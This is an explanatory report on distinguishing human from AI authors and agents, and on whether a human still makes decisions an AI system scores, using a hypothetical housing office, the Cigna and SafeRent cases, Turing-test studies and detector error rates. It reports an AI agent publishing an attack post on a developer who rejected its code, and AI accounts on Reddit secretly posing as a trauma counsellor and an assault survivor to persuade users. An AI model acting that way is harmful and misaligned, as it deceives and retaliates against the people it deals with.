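# Telling Humans from AI Agents, and Judging Whether a Human Still Makes the Decision

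## Who acted, and who decided

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or posting, rather than only answering questions. An agent can write a letter, open an account or complete a form much as a person would, so the organisation dealing with it often cannot immediately tell whether it is a person. Many organisations also use AI to rank cases or recommend outcomes, with a member of staff who signs the result. The two practical tasks are therefore to find out whether a person or an AI system wrote a text, visited a site, runs an account or took an action, and whether the person formally responsible for a decision still makes it.

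Identifying whether a human or an AI agent acted requires different evidence from judging whether a human made the decision. Actions leave traces such as wording, network traffic, timestamps or a signature. Decisions leave fewer, because the test is whether someone's judgement could have changed the outcome, and a signature looks the same whether or not it could. "The system decided" is shorthand for the system's output determining the outcome without any person weighing the case.

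### One office, four cases

A hypothetical city housing office receives 10,000 applications. Some applicants write their own, some have a chatbot draft the text, and some leave everything to an AI agent, which fills in and submits the office's web form. The office's software scores the applications and recommends whom to refuse, and a housing officer signs each refusal.

British councils already see something like the incoming half of this. Peters reports in *Drowning in AI tide* that one AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single planning application in Manchester. *Cutting admin, not corners* (2026), by MHCLG Digital at the British housing ministry, describes officers who gather evidence, assess eligibility and make the formal decisions on temporary accommodation, often with large caseloads spread over several computer systems. Such an office would understandably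 want a score.

Acting and deciding can come apart on either side of the counter.

| Case | On the applicant's side | Inside the office |
|---|---|---|
| A person acts and decides | An applicant writes and sends a letter | An officer reads the file, refuses and writes to the applicant |
| An agent acts on a person's decision | An applicant tells an agent to apply, and the agent submits the form | An officer reads the file and refuses; an agent sends the notice |
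| A person signs what a system decided | An applicant sends, unread, a claim that a chatbot chose and worded | An officer signs a batch of refusals without opening the files |
| A system does both | An agent with a loose brief applies to every scheme it finds | The system scores, refuses and sends the notice |

Knowing whether an officer or software sent a refusal doesn't establish who made the decision. An officer who sent it may have weighed the file or simply followed the score. If software sent it, an officer may still have read the whole file and decided beforehand.

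### A known actor and an unknown decider

A dispute over the American health insurer Cigna concerns whether its doctors made the decisions they signed. In 2023 ProPublica reported that a Cigna algorithm flagged mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests and treatments the company accepted for it, and that company doctors then signed off the denials in batches without seeing any patient records. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". By ProPublica's figures, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputes this account. A spokesperson told Becker's, for *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*, that the tool was a simple way to pay doctors faster and that the press had "grossly mischaracterized" it.

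Nobody doubts that doctors acted, but the plaintiffs' health plan required a medical director to decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that its doctors' control over the tool met this requirement. In March 2025 a California judge rejected that reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which tests only whether the plaintiffs have stated a plausible claim, as Courthouse News points out, so there is still no finding on what the doctors did.

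A tenant-screening case is closer to the housing office example, and neither company involved took responsibility for the decision. *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* (Bedayn, 2024) reports that Mary Louis applied for an apartment in Massachusetts in 2021 and learned by email that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy. The service included a score from a company called SafeRent Solutions. Louis appealed with landlords' references showing 16 years of rent paid early or on time. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". SafeRent's lawyers argued in court that SafeRent did not make the final decision either, because it only supplied a report and left the landlord to accept or refuse the applicant. The judge declined to dismiss the discrimination claims on that ground, and SafeRent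 settled for over $2.2 million without admitting fault.

Final decision authority is the power to settle an outcome, held formally and usable in practice. The management company held this power on paper but said it could not use it. A checker who looked only at the tenancy paperwork would have missed this.

The same doubt arises when the actor is a machine. In early 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a post attacking the developer Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code for the Python library matplotlib. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the post or read it in advance. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the piece without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had posed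 as an AI. The evidence that the agent acted alone included 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. But the operator could not be verified, and no activity logs existed beyond the agent's public actions on the code-hosting site GitHub.

These odds are one person's estimate, and that person was the target of the attack. They imply a 95% chance that an agent acted and a 25% chance that a human made the decision. Even if the agent decided on its own, people were involved. Somebody started it and gave it a personality file, which at some point came to include the line "Don't stand down", and the operator left it running for six days after the attack.

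On Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only, it was unclear whether agents or people were behind the posts from tens of thousands of accounts. A researcher at the security firm Wiz told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person posing as one had written a given post. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to try to detect human involvement. The software behind the agents activated each one at set intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent should post fairly regularly unless a person prompts it at other times. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the mean gap, so a higher score meant less regular posting. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0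 as human-influenced. The remaining 29.9% fell in between.

The method infers who makes the decisions from how regularly an account posts, and this inference can be wrong. Li acknowledges that an operator may have an agent post advertisements on a regular schedule. That account would look autonomous even though a person chose everything it promoted.

There are also many degrees between a person's decision and a system's. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, grades autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. One product can span several grades, depending on the task. An applicant who approves each field of the housing form and one who says "find me a flat" and leaves the rest to the system have both used an agent, and a checker should record which kind of use it was.

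### Five questions and the methods that answer them

"Was it AI?" is too vague to check. At the housing office it breaks into five separate questions.

| Question | At the housing office | Kind of method |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote this? | Did the applicant or a chatbot word the letter? | Detectors, watermarks, provenance records |
| Is this visitor a person? | Did a person or a bot fill in the web form? | Browser, network and behaviour signals |
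| Is this a distinct person? | Do 10,000 letters mean 10,000 applicants? | Identity checks, personhood credentials, links between accounts |
| Whom does this agent act for? | Which applicant told the agent to apply? | Signed records of delegation |
| Who made this decision? | Did the officer refuse, or did the score? | Inspection of the officer's information, time and power; the override rate |

A detector is a program that estimates from content alone whether AI produced it. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the generating system puts into its output and that a matching test can find later. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that states how the file was made and edited. All three concern how a text was made, so they can't show whether a housing applicant needs a home. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* notes that AI can help vulnerable people put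 a complaint into words, and Local Government Lawyer notes that public bodies have legal duties to consider complaints and requests properly, however much strain AI-generated ones cause. A chatbot that drafts a letter will often be carrying out a person's decision, so proof that AI wrote the letter is no reason to refuse that person a flat.

A bot is any software that acts on a website or runs an account automatically, whether or not it uses AI. Bots were easier to spot when they did not use real browsers. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents they studied sent traffic resembling an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only one of the 30, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests so that websites could verify where they came from. Behaviour on the page is therefore an important signal. In a test for *FP-Agent* (2026), a method that uses such behaviour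 detected all seven AI browsing agents, while bot detection from Cloudflare, a web-security company, detected one.

Even correctly identifying every visitor as human or AI would not show how many people are behind the visits. Moltbook had roughly 1.5 million agent accounts but only about 17,000 humans behind them, or some 88 accounts per person on average, according to figures in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*. A housing office with a queue would want to know whether one household had applied repeatedly. A personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real person that need not reveal their identity, addresses this without any analysis of the letter's style.

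The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that systems often log an agent's action as if the user had taken it directly, and recommends credentials that identify both the person who authorised the action and the agent that performed it. Identifying both is harder when agents hand work to other agents. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no protocol can prove which person authorised which action after three or four hand-overs. Even a sound delegation record proves only that the principal authorised the agent to apply, not that the principal chose what the agent wrote.

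The refusal itself contains no signal to scan, so the checker has to find out what the officer could see, how long the officer had, and whether the officer could overrule the score. The checker then looks at the override rate, the share of the system's recommendations that the officer rejects. Agreement alone proves little, since an officer may agree because the score is right or out of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

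### How often a flag is right

Tests for AI text and for bots usually label each case as machine or human. The false positive rate, F, is the share of human cases that the test labels as machine. The detection rate, D, is the share of machine cases that it labels as machine. The base rate, p, is the share of all tested cases that are machine.

An officer with a flagged letter on the desk needs something else, namely how likely it is that the flag is right. Of the office's 10,000 letters, p × 10,000 come from AI, and the test flags a fraction D of those. The other (1−p) × 10,000 come from people, and the test flags a fraction F of those too. Divide the correct flags by all the flags, and the 10,000 cancels:

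share of flags that are right = p·D / (p·D + (1−p)·F)

This is Bayes' rule for a yes-or-no test. If D equals F, the share of flags that are right is p, which is no better than choosing letters at random. If F is zero and D is not, every flag is right. More than half the flags are wrong whenever p is smaller than F / (D + F). A vendor can measure D and F, at least on material similar to the office's, but p depends on which letters the office receives, so the same detector's flags can be mostly right for one set of letters and mostly wrong for another.

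Measuring D and F also requires cases where somebody knows the true answer, and these can be hard to find. Li's main check on the Moltbook timing method used a 44-hour outage, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. The accounts with irregular rhythms came back first. This gives some support to the idea that irregular timing indicates human influence, but it doesn't provide either rate, so the formula can't be used to estimate how many of the accounts labelled human-influenced really were.

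### In the loop and on the loop

Policy on automated decisions tends to describe a person's position relative to the "loop", or decision process. A human in the loop must approve each action, while a human on the loop watches and can step in. A decision-support system recommends or ranks options and leaves the formal decision to a person. On paper, then, the housing office runs a decision-support system with a human in the loop.

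Whether a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop" depends on which process is meant. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a US Army lawyer's case for dropping these labels from defence policy, uses the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's speed and distance without the driver's help. If the process includes steering, or switching the system on and off, the driver is in the loop. If it includes only the control of speed and distance, the same driver is on the loop. Similarly, the housing officer is in the loop if the process is a single refusal, but nobody is in the loop if it is only the scoring step.

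DiNapoli's other complaint, that the labels set no minimum for the quality of the person's involvement, matters more to a checker. By ProPublica's account, Cigna's doctors were in the loop but spent 1.2 seconds on each claim. The law firm DLA Piper sees a similar weakness in many corporate AI projects, where a governance document keeps a person in the loop but the real workflow gives that person little time or information. The labels still describe who is supposed to approve what, and DiNapoli grants that they suit simple, self-contained processes.

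Meaningful human control is the requirement that people have enough understanding, time and power over a system for its outcomes to be attributable to them. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. According to *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024), its advocates argued that a person who presses a fire button when a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not substantively control the weapon.

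## What people can tell by reading and talking

The easiest way to tell whether a person or a machine wrote something is to read it or talk to the sender. Alan Turing described a formal version of this in 1950. In his imitation game, as *Who are you?* (2026) explains it, an interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden players, a woman and a man who pretends to be her. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He separately predicted that, around the year 2000, interrogators would be right at most 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning a machine and a person, and people often mistake these figures for part of the test. The CAPTCHA puzzles on websites are an automated descendant of the game.

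### Five minutes with two strangers

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator chatted in two windows, one with a person and one with an AI system, both trying to seem human. The chats lasted at most five minutes, with a median of eight messages, and then the interrogator had to pick the person. An AI system that nobody can tell from a person would be picked half the time.

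OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when instructed to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56% with the same persona. When the instructions gave only some background information and the aim of convincing the interrogator, GPT-4.5's win rate fell to 36% and LLaMa's to 38%. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, so most interrogators could spot a weak imitation. In a later round, 205 new participants had 15 minutes per game, three times as long as before, but GPT-5 still won 59% and LLaMa again won 56%, both with the persona.

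Most interrogators made small talk. Those who typed something bizarre or tried to override the system's instructions were the most accurate, but few did this, and Jones and Bergen couldn't tell whether these tactics worked or whether skilled interrogators happened to use them.

A Finnish test with a newer model had a similar result. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to do better than Americans, partly because models train on far less Finnish than English. Of 36 judges who questioned a person and ChatGPT 5.2, 17 picked the person, 16 picked the model and 3 were too unsure to count either way. With so few judges, the true accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 35% to 68%, so judges like these may have a modest ability to tell the two apart, but not a reliable one. Judges who relied on wording, grammar or slang were wrong more often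 than right. Those who relied on memories, tastes and feelings did slightly better than chance, but Jones and Bergen's interrogators did poorly with questions about human experiences, so it isn't clear what a checker should ask.

A housing officer would rarely have a person and a machine side by side to compare. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) tested judgements of one conversation partner at a time. Students who held the conversations were right 64% of the time, and students who only read the transcripts were right 60% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. An officer who reads a saved chat may therefore judge it about as well as one who took part. But readers labelled one version of GPT-4o with an informal persona as AI in only 16% of cases, while they labelled real people as AI in 27%. With equal numbers of each, most of the "AI" labels would have gone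 to people.

The text can still contain traces that people miss. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial software detector on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games. The detector picked the right conversation 89% of the time, compared with 55% for human judges.

### Readers who write with AI

Some people are good at recognizing AI writing in longer texts. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested readers on 300 English non-fiction articles, split into five batches of 60. Half came from American publications and half were written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. Four readers who did not use AI for writing judged the first batch. They labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five readers who often used AI for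 writing tasks such as editing or copywriting caught 93% of the AI articles in the same batch and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones. These five had no training and received no feedback.

These five then judged the other four batches, which included AI articles that the researchers had reworded or altered to sound more human. Their majority vote was wrong on one article out of 300, an AI article they judged to be human. Individual readers were less dependable. Over the whole set, they caught between 59% and 97% of the AI articles and mistook between 1% and 12% of the human articles for AI. The reader who caught 59% had done well on the first three batches, but took slang and contractions as signs of a human author. That reader caught 17% of the plain o1-pro articles and none of those altered to sound more human.

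The five readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%. They also noticed flawless grammar, a lack of surprises, and quotations in which every expert spoke the same way. Inexperienced readers tended to suspect any fancy word or neutral tone, while experienced ones knew which words models overuse, such as "testament".

Other studies of untrained readers give similarly poor results. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged short self-presentations with 50–52% accuracy. It also cites work on the older GPT-3 in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Teaching experience doesn't seem to be enough either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews such studies, including one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. But one informed reader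 in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) correctly judged 108 of 120 research-paper introductions, half of them written by Claude.

Jones and Bergen found no link between chatbot use and accuracy, which seems to contradict Russell and colleagues. The material probably explains much of the difference. Russell and colleagues' readers had whole articles, while Jones and Bergen's interrogators had only a handful of short messages from models using a persona that had done best in earlier trials. Also, someone who chats with a model every day may never have edited its prose. Neither result settles how well experienced readers would do on housing letters written by late-2026 models.

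### Voices and video

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played 300 listeners short clips of real voices and of clones from a commercial service. Listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. In a separate test, other listeners judged a clone and the real voice it copied to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. Longer clips and unscripted speech were easier to judge.

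Many studies find that people detect cloned voices with 60% to 80% accuracy, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). Native speakers have an advantage and training can help, but a computing education doesn't. Scam calls may be harder to judge, since listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) did worse than chance on average over 16 excerpts. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a friend's or partner's voice may be easier to check than a stranger's, though its listeners heard only unfamiliar voices. That would be little help to a housing officer, who doesn't know the applicants.

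The AI systems of 2025 were better at copying a voice than at keeping up a spoken conversation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking with nine speech systems and asked 397 online participants to judge the recordings. Participants mistook the systems for humans only 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system. The systems' answers made sense, but their rhythm was too regular and they lacked ordinary hesitations and breath sounds. Newer systems may well have closed some of this gap.

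The best result for video that Barrington and colleagues cite is an accuracy of 80% or more on political speeches, while other studies of people talking found performance only slightly better than chance. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) adds that people judge political speeches less accurately from text alone than with sound or video. These studies used recordings, often of speakers the audience knew well, and none tested viewers on a live video call, so an office that interviews applicants by video shouldn't count on 80% accuracy.

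### Real people taken for machines

Li and colleagues' participants also mistook real English speakers for machines 13% of the time, and real Chinese speakers 30% of the time. The table applies Bayes' rule to the detection and false positive rates from the studies above, assuming that one case in ten is AI.

| Judges | Study | Detection rate | False positive rate | Share of flags that are right |
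|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in live text chats | Rathi and colleagues | 60% | 29% | 19% |
| Students reading those chats | Rathi and colleagues | 53% | 27% | 18% |
| Listeners to voice clips | Barrington and colleagues | 61% | 33% | 17% |
| Lecturers reading academic excerpts | *Is it Cake or is it AI?* | 57% | 36% | 15% |
| Readers who don't write with AI | Russell and colleagues | 57% | 52% | 11% |
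| One informed reader of paper introductions | *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| One reader who writes with AI, on average | Russell and colleagues | 87% | 6% | 63% |
| Majority of five such readers | Russell and colleagues | 99% | 0% | 85–100% |

At the rates in the first five rows, an officer would wrongly suspect at least four people for every AI case caught. The last row has a range because the majority vote labeled none of the 150 human articles as AI, which could still happen if the actual false positive rate were as high as about 2%.

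### Four months on Change My View

The people in these tests knew they were judging, and most knew they might be dealing with a machine. Researchers from the University of Zurich ran an experiment on people who had no such warning. They used Change My View, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. AI accounts posted 1,783 comments there over about four months, according to The Decoder. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the accounts posed as, among others, a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor. Another bot searched users' profiles to tailor the replies. Users can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and the AI accounts received 137, about one for every 13 comments.

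Nobody in the community flagged the accounts, according to Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (2025). The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The absence of flags doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody had asked users to judge whether the accounts were human, and some may have kept suspicions to themselves. But a platform or public body that waits for complaints could miss such accounts for months.

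The users had not consented, and the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI. Its moderators called the study "psychological manipulation". According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), they also argued that it was unnecessary because OpenAI had run experiments with data from the same forum without involving unwilling people. The researchers replied that prior consent was impractical and that understanding AI persuasion justified the study. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning. Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

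### When to ask a person, and how many

Human judgement is worth using on a few longer texts when the stakes justify the effort and the readers regularly write with AI. These readers can also give reasons for their judgements, and an applicant can respond to those reasons. Human judgement is a poor basis for suspecting someone after a short chat or a call from an unfamiliar number.

One reader is too few, because a single blind spot can ruin the result, as it did for the reader who trusted slang. If readers made their mistakes independently, a majority vote of three readers of the average quality in Russell and colleagues' study would catch 95% of AI texts and wrongly flag 0.9% of human ones. Five would reach 98% and 0.2%. Voting does little for people who are guessing. Five of the inexperienced readers would catch about 62% of AI texts and wrongly flag about 54% of human ones. Real readers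 share some mistakes, so it helps to choose people who look for different things.

Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per text. At that price, a panel of five would cost $100,000 for the housing office's 10,000 letters, so a panel makes sense only for the few letters whose authorship matters. Reading sessions should also be short. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that people judging news texts improved over the first 15 to 20 and got worse after about 30. About 98% of their texts came from AI, so the study is weak evidence on how well people tell AI writing from human writing, but it is plausible that readers tire in any long session.

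The office shouldn't give a confident reader's vote more weight. Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 but did little better than chance, while the experts rated theirs at 4.4. The experts were less confident about the articles made to sound more human, yet their majority vote identified all of them correctly. Rathi and colleagues found that judges' estimates of their own accuracy did not predict it. In the Finnish test, judges who had considered the other party's memories and feelings were less sure, even though this approach worked better than judging by language. The office would learn more by testing each reader on letters whose origin it already knows.

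## Testing a text with an AI detector

Software can screen far more text than readers can. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard price of Pangram, a leading commercial detector, as $376 per 1,000 documents averaging 751 words. If the housing office's letters were that long, screening all 10,000 would cost about $3,760, compared with $100,000 for a panel of five experienced readers. At that price the office may be tempted to test every letter, and then even a small error rate would affect many people.

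### How detectors work

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words before it. The detector runs the text through such a model, notes the probability of each word that actually came next, and averages the results into a number called perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × sum of log p(word | earlier words) )

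Here n is the number of words. If the model gave every word a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. AI text tends to have low perplexity because the system that wrote it mostly picked likely words, so the detector flags any text below a threshold. This method needs a language model whose probabilities the tester can read, but no training examples.

Treating predictable text as a sign of AI can fail because people write predictable text too. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch points out that models find passages from their own training data unusually predictable. This could explain why, in late 2022, a detector was 98.7% confident that a machine had written a passage from Janelle Shane's 2019 book.

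DetectGPT, a method from 2023, compares a text with many slightly reworded copies of itself. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) explains that a model's own output tends to sit near a peak of probability, so small changes usually make it less likely, while changes to human text have a less consistent effect. The detector averages the log probabilities of the copies and subtracts this average from the log probability of the original. A large difference suggests that AI wrote the text. Because the copies share the original's subject, the comparison partly corrects for subjects that are predictable in themselves. However, the detector has to run a model many times for each text. It also works best with the model that produced the text, and the tester rarely knows which model that was.

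Binoculars uses two language models instead of altered copies of the text. Russell and colleagues note that it relies on cross-perplexity, which measures how unlikely one model's predictions are according to the other model's probabilities. Binoculars divides the text's log-perplexity by this figure. An odd topic raises both numbers, so it doesn't by itself make the text look human. The method needs two closely related models whose probabilities are accessible. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* found that open-source detectors that need no training couldn't detect AI-written reviews produced by newer models with varied instructions.

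Most commercial detectors are classifiers, neural networks trained to tell human texts from AI texts, often matched by topic and length. Pangram's developers also search for human texts that the network mistakes for AI text, then retrain it on these and on new AI text. GPTZero runs its classifier sentence by sentence. A classifier needs a large, current training set, and it can misjudge human writing unlike anything in that set. It also usually gives a score without reasons, so a writer accused of using AI has little to respond to.

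By late 2026, a general AI model could also identify who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues gave 72 models the same texts and instructions. GPT-4o, from 2024, got 55% right, and Claude Fable 5.2 got 94%. The choice of model still matters a lot, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labelled 14% of the fully human texts as AI.

These models explain their answers, but the explanations may not show what determined those answers. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date from before AI writing tools existed as evidence that a human wrote the text. When the researchers changed every year in 190 such documents to 2026, the model changed at most four verdicts, no more than when they reran the test without changes.

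### Setting up a test

The housing office first has to decide whether it wants to find any use of AI or only letters that AI mostly wrote. In Desai and colleagues' benchmarks, a human text counted as AI prose if a model had edited it at all, and the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only after heavier editing. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) recommends a different evaluation for each question, and prioritizes a low false positive rate when any AI involvement counts. The more useful question for a housing office is whether AI mostly wrote the letter, because the office has no reason to care about corrected spelling.

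The office next sets the highest false positive rate it will accept, which Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, call a policy cap. The tester scores texts that people certainly wrote, adjusts the threshold until the share flagged falls below the cap, and then measures how much AI text the detector still catches. The vendor's raw score cannot replace this process because the best threshold varies with the type of text. In Jabarian and Imas's data, the threshold that best separated human from AI text with Pangram was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels.

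The human texts should come from the office's own files. Letters that arrived before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 work well because almost any flag on them is a mistake. If the detector flags none of n human letters, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The office would therefore need 300 letters without a flag to show that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. To measure the detection rate, the office can have current AI models write letters from the facts in old cases.

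A general benchmark can't replace this step. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested freely available detectors on Kazakh text, and one of them flagged 81.4% of the human passages as machine-written. That detector also tended to score human text as more machine-like than machine text.

The office also needs a minimum text length. In Jabarian and Imas's tests on passages of under 50 words, false positive rates reached 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, both on restaurant reviews. NeurIPS (2026), an AI research conference that used Pangram on submitted papers, says the software normally evaluates text in blocks of 250 to 350 words. About 250 words is therefore a cautious minimum until the office's own test supports a lower one. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) suggests joining several short texts by the same author.

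Joining a person's texts before testing also avoids giving the detector several chances to flag that person wrongly. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found a higher false positive rate per applicant than per essay, because each applicant had submitted several essays. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, someone who wrote five letters without AI would have a 4.9% chance of at least one being flagged.

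### What the flags mean at the housing office

Suppose the office's test shows a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. If AI wrote 1,000 of the 10,000 letters, the detector flags 900 of them and 90 of the 9,000 human letters, so 9% of the flags are wrong. If AI wrote only 100, the detector flags 90 of them and 99 of the 9,900 human letters, so 52% of the flags are wrong.

| AI letters among 10,000 | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
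|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 90 | 1 | 1% |

The office doesn't know its base rate, but it can estimate it from the share of letters flagged, q:

base rate = (q − F) / (D − F)

If the detector flags 189 letters, q is 1.89% and the estimated base rate is 1%. When AI letters are rare, a small error in the false positive rate can change this estimate a lot. If the true false positive rate were 1.5% rather than 1%, the base rate estimated from the same 189 flags would be about 0.4%.

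Requiring a second detector to agree can remove many of the wrong flags. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Binoculars and an open version of Pangram on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance, so their mistakes were almost independent. If the office's two detectors each had a false positive rate of 1% and erred independently on human letters, both would wrongly flag only one in 10,000 of those letters. Both would still flag at least 80 of the 100 AI letters. The office would have to check on its own letters that the errors are independent, because two classifiers with similar training data may make the same mistakes.

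### Independent tests

Jabarian and Imas compared three commercial detectors and an older open-source one, RoBERTa, on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews. Four AI models wrote a matching passage for each. Desai and colleagues pooled 24 public datasets and measured false positives on 9,687 English texts whose human authorship they trusted. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran a smaller check with 200 human and 200 AI texts. The ranges in the table span the results for different AI models.

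| Test | Detector | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | Pangram | 0% | 97–99% |
| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 97–99.8% |
| | OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 63–97% |
| | RoBERTa | 95% | 98–99% |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0% | 97% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 97% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Pangram and GPTZero | 0% | 100% |

RoBERTa's high detection rate is meaningless because it flagged nearly everything. By the 3/n rule, a detector with no false positives on 200 texts could still have a false positive rate of up to 1.5%, and one with none on 9,687 texts could have a rate of up to 0.03%. One of Desai's co-authors works for Pangram, while Jabarian and Imas declare no conflict of interest and reached a similar result for Pangram.

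Vendors' figures for their rivals deserve more doubt. Pangram's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) gave OriginalityAI a false positive rate of 9.24%, over 80 times the rate Jabarian and Imas found for OriginalityAI a year later. Different texts and newer software may explain some of the gap.

Detectors are less accurate outside tidy benchmarks. The overlap on old web pages implies that the two detectors' false positive rates multiply to about 0.3%, which would be the case if each were 5.5%. Many web pages are short or messy, and the open version of Pangram isn't the commercial one. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports running GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 it had labelled human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which only Pangram flagged as AI. Nobody knows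 which detector was right about these articles. Rewriting AI text also lowers the detection rate, so a clean result doesn't prove that a person wrote the letter.

### Screening papers and peer reviews

Research conferences have used detectors on a large scale, and they can test them on old texts. ICLR, another AI conference, publishes researchers' reviews of submitted papers. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that 15,899 reviews for the 2026 conference were fully AI-generated. As a control, the company Pangram ran the same software, EditLens, on the 2022 reviews. EditLens labelled none as fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 as lightly edited.

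Other evidence supports many of the flags but not necessarily the total. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found 58 reviews that submitting authors had complained were AI-generated. Pangram had labelled 50 of them fully AI and two fully human, though people probably complain about the most obvious cases. *Sem-Detect* (2026) introduced a detector that also considers what a review argues, and compared it with EditLens on reviews of about 600 papers. EditLens labelled 24% of the reviews fully AI, while the new detector labelled only 5% that way. The two detectors disagreed mainly about reviews that a person and a model might both have shaped, so the reported share of "AI reviews" depends heavily on where a detector draws the line between mixed and fully AI.

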